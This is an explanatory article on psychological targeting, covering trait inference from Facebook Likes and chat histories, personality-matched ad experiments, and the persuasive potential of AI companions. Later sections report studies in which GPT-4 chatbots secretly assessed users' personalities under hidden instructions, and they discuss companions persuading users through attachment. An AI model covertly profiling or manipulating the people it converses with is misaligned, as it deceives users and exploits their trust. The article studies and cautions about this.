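# Psychological targeting on social media and the persuasive risk of AI companions

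## What psychological targeting is and how it works

Psychological targeting means estimating people's traits, motives or moods from data about them, then choosing or writing messages to fit. Matz, Appel and Kosinski (2020), in *Privacy in the Age of Psychological Targeting*, define it as extracting psychological profiles from digital footprints in order to influence attitudes, emotions or behaviour at scale. A digital footprint is the record a person leaves online, including posts, purchases, searches, chats and Facebook "Likes". Most people first heard of the practice through the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of profiling millions of Facebook users without their consent. Academic psychologists had already been studying it for some years (LSE Business Review, *Rethinking privacy in the age of psychological targeting*, 2019).

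Long before psychological targeting, advertisers used demographic targeting, which sorts people by age, sex, income or place, and behavioural targeting, which sorts them by what they have done. An article from the University of Cambridge gives an example that combines the two: women aged 18 to 45 who searched for the soccer World Cup between two and four in the afternoon. An advertiser who buys that audience doesn't know what the women are like. Psychological targeting adds a guess about their character, which can be based on the same data. If a user likes a science fiction series, an advertiser using behavioural targeting offers her the box set, while one using psychological targeting takes the Like as a sign that she is introverted and shows her a quiet advertisement for something unrelated.

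Psychological targeting differs from microtargeting and product personalisation. Microtargeting means sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on any kind of data, so a campaign that writes one leaflet for farmers and another for nurses is microtargeting without any psychology. Product personalisation changes the product itself, while psychological targeting changes only the pitch. As an example of personalisation, Matz and Kosinski (2019), in *Using Consumers' Digital Footprints for More Persuasive Mass Communication*, imagine online stores and car displays that adjust their functions to each user's inferred profile.

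### Personality and mood

Much of the research describes personality with the Big Five, a model that scores people on five dimensions. Openness is a taste for novelty and ideas over convention. Conscientiousness is self-control and diligence, and extraversion is enjoyment of company and stimulation. Agreeableness is kindness and cooperation, and neuroticism is a tendency toward worry and low mood (some researchers reverse this scale and call it emotional stability). Each dimension is a continuous scale with many people near the middle, so who counts as an "introvert" depends on where someone sets the cutoff.

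Researchers usually measure the Big Five with a questionnaire. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) used scores from one with 100 items, which advertisers can't expect millions of strangers to fill in before seeing an advertisement. Advertisers also can't observe traits directly, as they can past purchases. According to *Using Big Data as a Window into Consumers' Psychology* (Matz and Netzer, 2017), a phone company that wanted to reach extraverts once had little choice but to pick television programmes it supposed they watched. An inferred profile, which is an estimate of someone's traits from their digital footprint, replaces the questionnaire. But most of the algorithms that make these estimates learn from people who answered one, so if those people described themselves too favourably, the estimates will be biased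 in the same way.

A trait is also different from a passing state. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) describes traits as patterns of thinking, feeling and behaving that stay consistent over time and across situations, and states as the same kinds of thoughts, feelings and behaviour over a shorter period. It cites earlier findings that differences between people account for only 18 to 33 per cent of the variation in momentary Big Five states. The rest is variation within each person, who may be talkative at lunch and withdrawn by evening. Extraversion, which is popular with advertising researchers, fluctuates the most. So even with a perfect trait score, an advertiser knows only how someone tends to be, not what state they are in when they see the advertisement.

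Targeting people by mood would avoid this problem, but it requires fresh data. Matz and Netzer list studies that predicted mood or emotion from speech and writing, video, wearable devices, phone sensors and the weather. They see commercial value in such predictions because people in a good mood rely more on rules of thumb and judge products more favourably.

### Why a matched message might persuade

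The core of the theory is that people want different things from the same object. *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which Jacob Hirsh of the University of Toronto and two colleagues wrote five advertisements for one mobile phone. All five used the same picture, but each had a paragraph aimed at the motive behind a different Big Five trait. The version for extraverts promised "you'll always be where the excitement is", and the version for people high in neuroticism read "Stay safe and secure with the XPhone." The 324 participants rated the advertisements and filled in a personality questionnaire. Each advertisement got better ratings from people whose personality it matched. However, the researchers had asked the participants to pay attention, and people who rate an advertisement highly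 may not buy the product.

Researchers call the general technique message matching. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and Madzelan (2022), in *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior*, define it as designing and distributing messages so that their features align with characteristics of the audience. Motivational matching aligns them with what the audience wants. *Brain and Behavior in Persuasion* (2025) suggests that matching works because the messages seem more relevant to the reader and are easier to process. For example, readers who rely on feelings can more easily process an appeal about how good exercise feels, while those who rely on facts find health statistics easier.

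The theory depends on a disputed assumption that different people respond differently to the same message. If responses barely differ, the same message works best for nearly everyone, and a campaign gains almost nothing by sorting its audience. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), a study of an OpenAI language model, notes the dispute but supports the view that tailoring works. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) likewise describes a gap between campaign operatives' clear belief in microtargeting and research findings, which are more muted and conditional.

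Matched messages can also backfire, and *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) collects cases in which they did. A message that fits one person can be a mismatch for another. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* (2025) reports two experiments on such mismatches with American adults. In the larger, with 1,101 participants, appeals to mismatched political values (conservative values for liberal readers, for example) hurt persuasion more than appeals to matching values helped it.

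### One advertisement through four steps

Psychological targeting involves inferring a trait, forming a segment of people who seem to share it, then writing a message for that trait and delivering it to the segment. For example, a hypothetical firm that sells tea by subscription might want to reach introverts on Facebook.

The tea firm has never met these people, so it has to infer which of them are introverted. It consults a database of volunteers who gave researchers both their Likes and their personality questionnaire scores, and looks for pages whose fans score low on extraversion on average. The 2017 Facebook experiments of Matz and colleagues used such a database, and their list of introverted Likes included "Stargate" and "Computers." The firm then writes two versions of an ad for the same tea at the same price. The introverts' version shows a single mug beside an open book, with the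 line "One cup, one chapter, nobody at the door." The extraverts' version shows a crowded kitchen table, with the line "Put the big pot on, they're all coming." The firm targets the introverts' version at everyone the platform associates with the pages it found, including Stargate fans who are in fact sociable.

The platform delivers the ads, and the firm cannot simply ask it to show them to introverts. Facebook offered no direct targeting by psychological trait in 2017, and *Advanced targeting*, a page for advertisers that Facebook's owner, Meta, updated in June 2026, lists no personality field. It does list interests, relationship status, schools, employers, behaviours such as frequent travel, and life events such as a wedding within the past year. An advertiser who knows which interests go with a trait can target those interests instead.

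Advertisers can also target people by uploading contact lists. Suppose the tea firm once ran a personality quiz on its website and kept the answers with people's email addresses. It can select those who scored low on extraversion and upload their addresses to Meta. Meta's *Customer File Custom Audiences* explains that the firm first hashes the data, which means running each address through a formula that turns it into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. Meta compares these strings with hashed details of its own users and adds those who match to the audience. It does not need to know what the people on the list have in common to do this. In September 2025, Meta began to flag and block audiences that suggest a specific health condition or financial status. Its examples include "diabetes" and "credit score" but not personality.

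The platform's automation can then widen the audience the advertiser has chosen. Meta's *Advantage+ audience* describes a setting that lets the delivery system search for viewers beyond that audience, within a few fixed limits, including location, minimum age, language and excluded lists. The setting is on by default if the advertiser leaves the main targeting options alone. Meta's *Advantage Targeting* adds that Meta automatically switches on the expansion of interests and lookalikes (audiences that resemble an existing list) for many campaign goals, including app installations and purchases on other websites. This could hinder or help the tea firm's psychological targeting. The system might show the quiet advertisement to many extraverts because they also buy tea. Or, if introverts respond to it more, the system might learn to find them from their responses alone, and the firm would reach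 them without anyone having inferred their personalities.

A failure at any one step can cancel the effect. Inference fails when a clue becomes outdated. Matz and colleagues suggest that liking *Game of Thrones* may have signalled introversion when the series began in 2011, but less so once it was widely watched. The message itself can also fail to engage the trait. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (2026) tested tailored messages about smartwatches and influenza vaccination, and its first study found a matching effect only for vaccine messages aimed at conscientious people.

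Errors in the segment or in delivery reduce the gain from targeting by mixing other people into the audience. Suppose, with invented figures, that the quiet advertisement wins 2 more buyers per 1,000 introverts than the firm's ordinary one, but loses 3 per 1,000 extraverts. Shown only to introverts, it gains 2 buyers per 1,000 viewers. If a fifth of the viewers are extraverts, the gain falls to 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3, or 1 per 1,000. If two fifths are extraverts, it falls to 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3, or zero, and the firm would have done as well with its ordinary advertisement even though most viewers are still introverts.

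### Measuring the effect

Studies of online advertising mostly count clicks and conversions. A conversion is the action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or an app installation. The click rate is the number of clicks divided by either the number of times the advertisement appeared or the number of people it reached, and the conversion rate is calculated the same way. The two versions of each rate can differ because one person may see the same advertisement several times. Matz and colleagues define the click rate by the number of times the advertisement appeared, but tabulate their results by the number of people reached.

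To compare two groups, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of buying are the number of people who bought divided by the number who didn't, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so that 1 means no difference. It says nothing about how common buying was in the first place. Here are two invented campaigns, each with 10,000 people per group:

| | Buyers, matched message | Buyers, mismatched message | Odds ratio | Difference |
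|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare purchase | 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.01 percentage points |
| Common purchase | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1.71 | 10 percentage points |

In both campaigns, the matched message produces 50% more sales. In the first, that means one extra buyer per 10,000 people. Purchase rates in real advertising are close to those in the first row. One of the 2017 Facebook campaigns reached 3.1 million people and brought in 390 purchases. The effect can still be useful to an advertiser, because one extra sale per 10,000 people becomes 300 when three million see the advertisement, but the great majority of those three million people do nothing different.

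Persuasion trials usually measure attitudes instead, and report a percentage-point effect, which is the difference between two groups' average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. If people who read a message average 56 and people who read nothing average 50, the effect is 6 points.

The comparison group matters as much as the unit. Suppose a tailored message moves people by 6 points, a mismatched one by 1, and the best single message sent to everyone by 5. A study that compares tailored with mismatched messages will find a gap of 5 points, but the targeting advantage, the extra persuasion from tailoring over the best single message, is 1 point. A campaign deciding whether to pay for profiles should use the smaller figure, because it would not deliberately send mismatched messages.

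### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used mainly for a continuing personal relationship rather than for tasks. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a language model with a persistent character and a memory of earlier conversations, and cites Replika and Character.AI as examples. Two American states now define the category in law. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's covers systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. Both exclude customer service bots and systems sold for efficiency, although people also turn to general assistants for company.

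Three features of AI companions might change this picture, starting with private disclosure. The tea firm had to guess at introversion from a television series, but a companion's user may tell it that she dreads parties and has been lonely since her divorce. People confided in chatbots long before language models. Rijo gives the example of ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly turned users' sentences back into questions.

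A chatbot can also adapt during a conversation by trying one argument, reading the reply and then trying a different one. The firm finished its advertisement before anyone saw it, so it could not answer a reader who thought the tea was too expensive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* says that microtargeting used to be limited by the work of profiling people and writing for them, and by the lack of dialogue, and suggests that language models may remove these limits. With a chatbot, profiling, writing and delivery all happen within a single conversation.

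AI companions may also persuade through attachment, which has no counterpart among the four steps. A user whose companion has asked about her day every evening for a year may trust it in a way she wouldn't trust a banner advertisement. She might take its advice about tea, or about a political candidate, much as she would a friend's. She might equally discount the advice because she remembers that a company runs the companion.

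## How accurately traits can be read from online behaviour and text

The tea firm's plan depends on its guess that people who like certain pages are introverted. Since the early 2010s, psychologists have been measuring how accurate such guesses are, first using Facebook Likes and later using language models to analyse posts and chats.

### Predicting traits from Likes

The Facebook application myPersonality, which ran from 2007 to 2012, was a real counterpart to the volunteer database in the tea example. It let users take genuine psychological tests and donate their profile data to research. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used this data in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* to study what could be learned about 58,466 Americans from their Likes.

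They began with a huge table that had a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, with a 1 where the user had liked the item and a 0 everywhere else. The average user had 170 Likes, so nearly every cell held a 0. To make the table manageable, the researchers applied singular value decomposition, a technique that finds Likes which tend to occur together and replaces them with a smaller number of summary scores, called components. This left each user with 100 component scores. A linear regression then predicted each numerical attribute as a weighted sum of the components, for example:

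age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here C₁ to C₁₀₀ are a user's component scores, and α and the β weights are the values that best fit users whose age the researchers knew. For yes-or-no attributes, the researchers used logistic regression, which outputs a probability. To avoid testing the model on the same people used to fit it, they split the sample into ten parts and predicted the attributes of people in each part using weights fitted to the other nine.

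Kosinski and his co-authors scored the numerical predictions by their correlation with the true values, written r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or below for the other three Big Five traits. They stressed that the openness figure was close to 0.50, the correlation between the same people's scores when they took the questionnaire twice. But 0.50 is low for a personality test. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) puts the stability of people's trait rankings at about 0.6 even over several years. So the two openness figures may be close as much because the 20-item questionnaire was unreliable as because Likes predict openness well.

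Other attributes were easier to predict than personality. The model distinguished African Americans from white Americans in 95% of cases, men from women in 93%, gay from straight men in 88% and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. A campaign with access to Likes could therefore guess someone's party much more reliably than their level of neuroticism. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and posts, with a correlation of up to 0.43 between predicted and actual income.

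These percentages are the chance that the model, given one random person from each group, will correctly identify which is which. Identifying the members of a small group within a larger sample is much harder. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay by the researchers' definition. If the scores of gay and straight men followed bell curves of equal width, and someone flagged the 4.3% of men with the highest scores, about 40% of those flagged would be gay.

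Few of the useful Likes explicitly revealed the trait they predicted. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker but more popular signals, such as liking "Britney Spears". Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, despite having no apparent connection to it. Even a single Like made predictions better than chance, and each additional Like improved them by a smaller amount.

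### "More accurate than a friend"

Two years later Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared the algorithm's personality judgements with people's. Their abstract, reprinted by the psychology blog MindBlog (2015), reports a correlation of 0.56 for computer judgements from Likes and 0.49 for judgements by the participants' Facebook friends. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Computers using digital footprints are better judge of personality than friends* (2015), included a comparison that was popular with newspapers. The computer needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227.

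"More accurate" here means closer to participants' own answers on a personality questionnaire. The algorithm had learned to predict those answers from Likes using thousands of completed questionnaires, whereas the friends filled in a short questionnaire about someone they knew. If a friend correctly rated a man as less agreeable than he believed he was, that rating would have counted as less accurate.

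The researchers partly answered this objection by also checking the judgements against life outcomes, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's scores predicted these outcomes better than the friends' scores did, and predicted some of them better than the participants' own scores. This is good evidence that the algorithm detects real differences between people, though not necessarily differences in personality. A score built from Likes can partly reflect someone's politics or drinking rather than the trait it is named after.

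The human benchmark is also unstable. Among 68 myPersonality users whose friends had rated them, the friends' ratings correlated with self-ratings at only about 0.30 on average (Peters and Matz, 2023, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*).

### What a correlation of 0.4 means for one person

The 0.56 is also at the high end for this kind of research. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, pooled the available studies and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Predictions improved when researchers combined several kinds of footprint and added demographic data. Marengo (2023), in *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data*, reports that a 2020 meta-analysis limited to Facebook found an average correlation of about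 0.34.

Correlations are hard to picture, but there is a simple way to translate them. Suppose an advertiser wants to know only whether someone falls in the more introverted or the more extraverted half of the population. If predicted and measured scores are normally distributed and correlate at r, the chance of choosing the correct half is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r at 0.4, arcsin(r) is about 0.41, and dividing by π gives 0.13, so the chance is 63%. A coin toss gets 50%.

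| Correlation | Example | Correct half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | Agreeableness from social media, 2018 meta-analysis | 59% |
| 0.40 | Extraversion from social media, 2018 meta-analysis | 63% |
| 0.49 | Facebook friends, 2015 study | 66% |
| 0.56 | Computer using Likes, 2015 study | 69% |

If the tea firm sorts 1,000 people this way at a correlation of 0.4, about 185 of the 500 it labels as introverts will actually be in the extraverted half. In the earlier invented example, the quiet advertisement won 2 extra buyers per 1,000 introverts and lost 3 per 1,000 extraverts. With 37% extraverts in the segment, the net gain is 0.63 × 2 − 0.37 × 3, or about 0.15 buyers per 1,000 viewers. At a correlation of 0.29, the firm would lose slightly by targeting.

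An advertiser can do better by targeting only the tenth of people predicted to be most introverted. About 77% of them will be in the introverted half, and the gain rises to about 0.85 per 1,000, but the advertiser then reaches only a tenth of its audience. Field experiments are needed to test whether real matched advertisements produce gains or losses close to these, because prediction studies don't measure that.

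### Limits of the predictions

Some of the error comes from the questionnaires. If people's answers on two occasions correlate at only 0.50, even a perfect measure of the underlying trait could not correlate with a single set of answers above about 0.71, the square root of 0.50. An algorithm's estimates may therefore be a little more accurate than its score suggests. But the algorithm also picks up bias from flattering self-descriptions, and a high correlation with the questionnaire answers doesn't rule this bias out.

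*Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* notes that Big Five traits are also correlated with one another, with correlations between pairs commonly above 0.2 and sometimes reaching 0.3. People targeted for low extraversion will therefore tend to differ from the population on other traits too, so if they respond well to an ad, the advertiser can't be sure which trait was responsible.

Single Likes can go out of date, as the one for *Game of Thrones* may have done, but broad interests seem to hold up better. In *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, Marengo and Settanni (2024) gave a personality questionnaire to 601 Facebook users and grouped up to ten years of their past Likes into topics. Conscientious people had consistently shown less interest in leisure and entertainment over those years. The sample was small, young and nearly three quarters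 female, but the result suggests a model built on topics would go out of date more slowly than one built on individual pages.

Predictions that are poor for individuals can still describe groups well, because the errors largely cancel out in an average. Kosinski and his co-authors found that people who liked "Hello Kitty" tended to be high in openness and low in conscientiousness, but many of them could still be conscientious. In the tea firm's segment of 500, the average person would be about a third of a standard deviation more introverted than the population. That may be enough for an advertiser, who cares about total sales, but it would be a bad basis for any decision about a particular person, such as whether to hire her.

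### Language models that read posts and speech

Algorithms like those from 2013 need data from thousands of volunteers who have supplied both a digital footprint and a completed personality questionnaire. Companies with plenty of data had an advantage, and Facebook obtained a patent on inferring personality from users' communications. General-purpose language models removed much of the need for such data, since anyone can paste in text and ask for a personality rating.

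Peters and Matz gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 Facebook status updates from each of 1,000 myPersonality users and asked the models to rate each user from 1 to 5 on the Big Five traits. The average correlation with the users' own questionnaire scores was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, which means the models would place a user in the correct half of the group on a trait about 59% and 60% of the time, respectively. An earlier algorithm trained specifically on Facebook text had averaged 0.37. The GPT models were less accurate, but they needed no training data for the task, and the first 20 updates contained much of the information they could use.

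For several traits, the models' ratings were closer to users' own scores for women than for men. GPT-3.5 was also less accurate for older users on openness and conscientiousness. However, the correlations between the models' ratings and users' own scores didn't differ significantly between groups. The models misjudged the general level of men's scores but ranked men against one another about as well as they ranked women.

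Later studies have had mixed results using language models to infer personality from spoken language. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had commercial models score people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, ratings by people who know the person usually do. In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results from interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They tested four models, including GPT-5 Mini, and no correlation exceeded 0.27. The models gave too many people moderate or high scores, especially for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and prompting them to reason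 step by step hardly helped.

The design of the Zhu study probably explains part of the gap. Its questionnaire was a crude measure, with only ten items, two for each trait. The researchers also removed punctuation and common words such as "I" and "not" from the transcripts before giving them to the models, which took away cues a reader would use. And the participants came from studies of stressful or changing periods in life, when what people say may reflect their current state more than their usual character. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a newer model will judge personality better. Training also matters. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that customised models agreed best with self-reports and that models used without any training examples did worst.

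### Real chat histories

People tell chatbots things they would not post on Facebook. Two studies from 2026 used actual ChatGPT histories, which volunteers exported and handed over.

For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 users and trained RoBERTa, a small, older language model, to classify each user as low, medium or high on each trait. It beat chance in several cases but not all. Extraversion showed up most clearly in chats about relationships and personal reflection, which AI companions encourage. In those chats, accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms (for example, 48% instead of 33%).

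Press coverage emphasised a different figure, an accuracy of up to 61% (Desmarais, 2026, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*). Agreeableness and emotional stability were the easiest traits to predict, conscientiousness was the hardest, and longer chat histories gave better results. The 61% is a best case, and it can't be compared with the 63% in the table above because it comes from sorting people into three categories. If the three groups were equal in size, random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and a correlation of 0.4 would correspond to about 45% accuracy. But if most people fell into the medium group, a model could score well by predicting "medium" every time.

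In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found that language models can still infer an author's personal attributes from anonymised text. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested the assumption that chat logs are safe to hold and share once names and other identifying details are removed. They studied demographics rather than personality, using complete chat histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of all the messages contained personal information, most often about work, education, habits or state of mind. They deleted every message that a language model, Llama 3.3, had flagged as an explicit statement about things like age, gender or religion, then asked the same model to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest.

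They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a model applies a label wrongly and when it misses people the label fits:

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The first 5% of a history was typically enough to infer country and gender. The country result is partly unsurprising, since the language someone writes in narrows down their likely country. The filter may also have missed some disclosures that later helped the model.

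The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, largely because it took technical questions as a sign that the user was male. It placed many Pakistanis and Nigerians in the United States or Britain when they wrote fluent English or showed technical skill. It identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over, and discussing 3D modelling software was enough for it to classify someone as young. An advertiser who relied on such a model would target young male programmers accurately but send the wrong messages to middle-aged Nigerian women.

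For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers could also compare chats with Google and YouTube histories. Chats were the best source for age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income. Voting preference was hard to infer from any source, with a top score of 0.52. By this measure, chat logs are about as revealing as search histories, though for somewhat different traits.

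### Chatbots that ask questions

All of these models read what people had already written or said. A chatbot can also steer the conversation, and *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) tested how much that helps. In the study, 566 Americans each exchanged 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot, then filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire. They knew they were talking to an AI but not why. Each participant's chatbot had one of three hidden instructions, assigned at random: to be a helpful assistant, to get to know the user, or to get to know the user while secretly assessing their Big Five traits. Afterwards, GPT-4 rated each participant's personality from the transcript.

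| Chatbot's instruction | Average correlation | Correct half |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 0.12 | 54% |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 57% |
| Secretly assess personality | 0.44 | 65% |

A chatbot that asks questions therefore infers traits more accurately than one that only responds, and because the assignment was random, the difference must come from how the chatbot behaved. Accuracy also depends heavily on what it asks. Friendly curiosity produced a lower correlation than GPT-4 had achieved by reading 200 Facebook updates, while questions aimed at the traits produced a higher one, although the two studies used different people and questionnaires. Interview questions seem to fall in between. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an average correlation of 0.37 for a model built on more than three million job interview transcripts.

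Participants found the chatbot that secretly assessed them about as natural and pleasant as the one that was only getting to know them, and more natural than the plain assistant. Accuracy varied little by gender, age, race, education or income, but the groups were too small to rule out moderate differences.

Fifteen messages is a short conversation, and Peters and his co-authors expect longer or repeated ones to reveal more. They also suspect that people who bring a real problem to an assistant would reveal more than their paid participants did. The study also used GPT-4, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. An AI companion already has months of conversation and a reason to ask personal questions. Its operator could turn it from a friendly listener into a personality assessor by changing only a few lines of instructions that the user never sees.

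## Field experiments with personality-matched ads on Facebook and Instagram

Matz and colleagues tested whether people buy more when an ad fits their personality. They ran three real advertising campaigns, for a beauty retailer, a crossword app and a puzzle game, which together reached about 3.7 million people. The summary published in 2017 reported up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases from matched ads. Results differed considerably between the campaigns, and critics have disputed whether matching caused the increases.

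### One Like per person

The researchers used Likes as stand-ins for traits, as the tea firm had. For the beauty campaign, they began with 65,536 Likes and averaged the extraversion scores of the American myPersonality users who had liked each one. They dropped any Like with fewer than 400 followers, because its average would be unreliable, and any whose followers stood out on one of the other four Big Five traits. From the remaining Likes that Facebook offered as targeting interests, they chose the eight with the highest average extraversion and the eight with the lowest. The crossword campaign used ten Likes for high openness and ten for low openness.

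At the time, Facebook let advertisers combine interests only with "or". A woman entered the extraverted audience if Facebook associated her with "Making People Laugh" or any of the other seven interests, and the researchers knew nothing else about her personality. Kosinski's 2013 models had used an average of 170 Likes per person. Matz and her co-authors call their results a conservative estimate because a fuller profile would sort people better.

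The sorting was weak, especially at the introverted end. Followers of the extraverted Likes averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean on extraversion, but followers of the introverted Likes averaged only 0.20 below it. If their scores were normally distributed with the same spread as the general population's, about 42% of the "introverts" were more extraverted than the average person. The averages also came from Americans who had used myPersonality by 2012, while the beauty ads went to women in Britain.

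Facebook gave the researchers totals for each audience but no data on individuals. They regarded this as protecting users' privacy, although it also meant they could not ask anyone for consent. They pointed out that an advertiser could still get round the anonymity by showing a link only to followers of a page that introverts like, since anyone who clicked it would unknowingly reveal something about themselves. With only totals, the researchers also could not see which kinds of people within an audience had received which ad, and this became the centre of the later dispute.

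### The beauty retailer

Professional designers made five ads for introverts and five for extraverts, and 38 female students confirmed that the two sets looked different in the intended way. For seven days the researchers showed both sets to both audiences, all of them British women aged 18 to 40. This gives four combinations:

| Audience | Ads | People reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 | Cost per purchase |
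|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Introverted (matched) | 762,197 | 121 | 15.9 | £7.80 |
| Introverted | Extraverted | 762,218 | 62 | 8.1 | £15.93 |
| Extraverted | Extraverted (matched) | 814,308 | 117 | 14.4 | £8.32 |
| Extraverted | Introverted | 791,270 | 90 | 11.4 | £10.41 |

Matched ads brought in 238 purchases from 1,576,505 people, or 15.1 per 100,000. Mismatched ads brought in 152 from 1,553,488, or 9.8 per 100,000. The odds ratio was 1.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.25 to 1.90, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The absolute difference was about five purchases per 100,000 women. Based on the figures in the table, advertising cost about £8 per purchase for matched ads and £12.70 for mismatched ones.

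The introverted ads were the better single set to show everyone, with 13.6 purchases per 100,000 across both audiences. Matching added about 1.5 purchases per 100,000 to that, a gain of 11%, much less than 54%. Even this gain is uncertain, because introverts see the same ads under either plan and the whole difference depends on extraverts, who made 117 purchases after seeing the extraverted ads and 90 after seeing the introverted ones. If the two sets sold equally well to extraverts, chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time.

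Matched and mismatched ads drew clicks from the same share of the people they reached, 0.33%. If the purchases came through those clicks, 4.6% of the women who clicked a matched ad bought something, compared with 3.0% of those who clicked a mismatched one. This difference is a little odd, because an ad has most of its effect before a woman reaches the shop's website. Perhaps the matched ads left a more favourable impression or attracted women who were readier to buy, or perhaps Facebook showed those ads to keener shoppers.

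### The crossword app

The second campaign advertised a crossword app to Americans for twelve days, with one ad for people high in openness and one for people low in it. It ran on Facebook, Instagram and Audience Network, through which Facebook places ads in other companies' apps. Matz and her co-authors describe only this one of their three campaigns as running on Instagram, and their results combine all three outlets, so the experiments give no separate estimate for Instagram.

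Overall, matching again seemed to work. People who saw a matched ad had 1.38 times the odds of clicking and 1.31 times the odds of installing the app. But the two audiences behaved differently:

| Audience | Ad | People reached | Clicked | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low openness | Low openness (matched) | 18,210 | 1.63% | 0.96% |
| Low openness | High openness | 8,926 | 1.25% | 0.41% |
| High openness | High openness (matched) | 29,277 | 1.46% | 0.48% |
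| High openness | Low openness | 27,763 | 1.06% | 0.54% |

People low in openness installed the app more than twice as often after seeing the ad written for them as after seeing the ad written for people high in openness. People high in openness installed it slightly less often after seeing their own ad, but that difference was well within the range of chance. The app's maker could therefore have shown everyone the low-openness ad without profiling anyone. Compared with that approach, the advantage of targeting was zero or slightly negative, even though matched ads beat mismatched ones by a statistically significant margin.

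In this campaign, people high in openness clicked more on the ad that matched them but did not install the app more often. In the beauty campaign, matched ads were associated with more purchases but not more clicks. Studies of matched ads that count only clicks could therefore miss a real effect on sales or suggest one that doesn't exist.

### The puzzle game

The third campaign was for a bubble shooter game whose maker was already targeting American women aged 35 and over who had connections to similar games, such as Farmville. The researchers looked those games up in the myPersonality data and found that their followers were fairly introverted. Using the same picture for both ads, they then compared the company's standard text, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with a gentler one: "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

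The gentler text reached 209,480 people and led to 784 installations, or 0.37%. The standard text reached 324,770 people and led to 1,053 installations, or 0.32%. The gentler text therefore led to five more installations per 10,000 people, and each installation cost $2.91 instead of $3.21. Unlike the other two campaigns, this one compared a tailored ad with what the company would otherwise have run.

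It is also the weakest evidence for matching, because there was only one audience. The new text may have worked because the women were introverted, or because a tired person of any temperament would prefer an ad about winding down to one about shooting. Matz and her co-authors say that further analysis in their supplement shows general appeal was not the only reason for the gain, but that leaves open how much of the gain general appeal explains.

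### Matching, or just a better ad?

Byron Sharp, a marketing professor at the University of South Australia, and his colleagues argued that good creative work explains the gains better than matching does. In a 2018 release from the university, Sharp called the assumption that customised messages beat mass appeals "purely speculation" and said there was "no real proof that psychographic targeting offers anything extra".

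The first two campaigns allow a partial test of this, because each audience saw both kinds of ad. An ad that is simply better should do better with both audiences. In the beauty campaign, the introverted ads did clearly better among introverts and the extraverted ads did slightly better among extraverts, a reversal that differences in general quality can't produce. In the crossword campaign, though, one ad did at least as well as the other with both audiences. Quality can't explain why its lead was so much larger among people low in openness, but the advertiser could have chosen that ad for both audiences knowing only that it was better overall.

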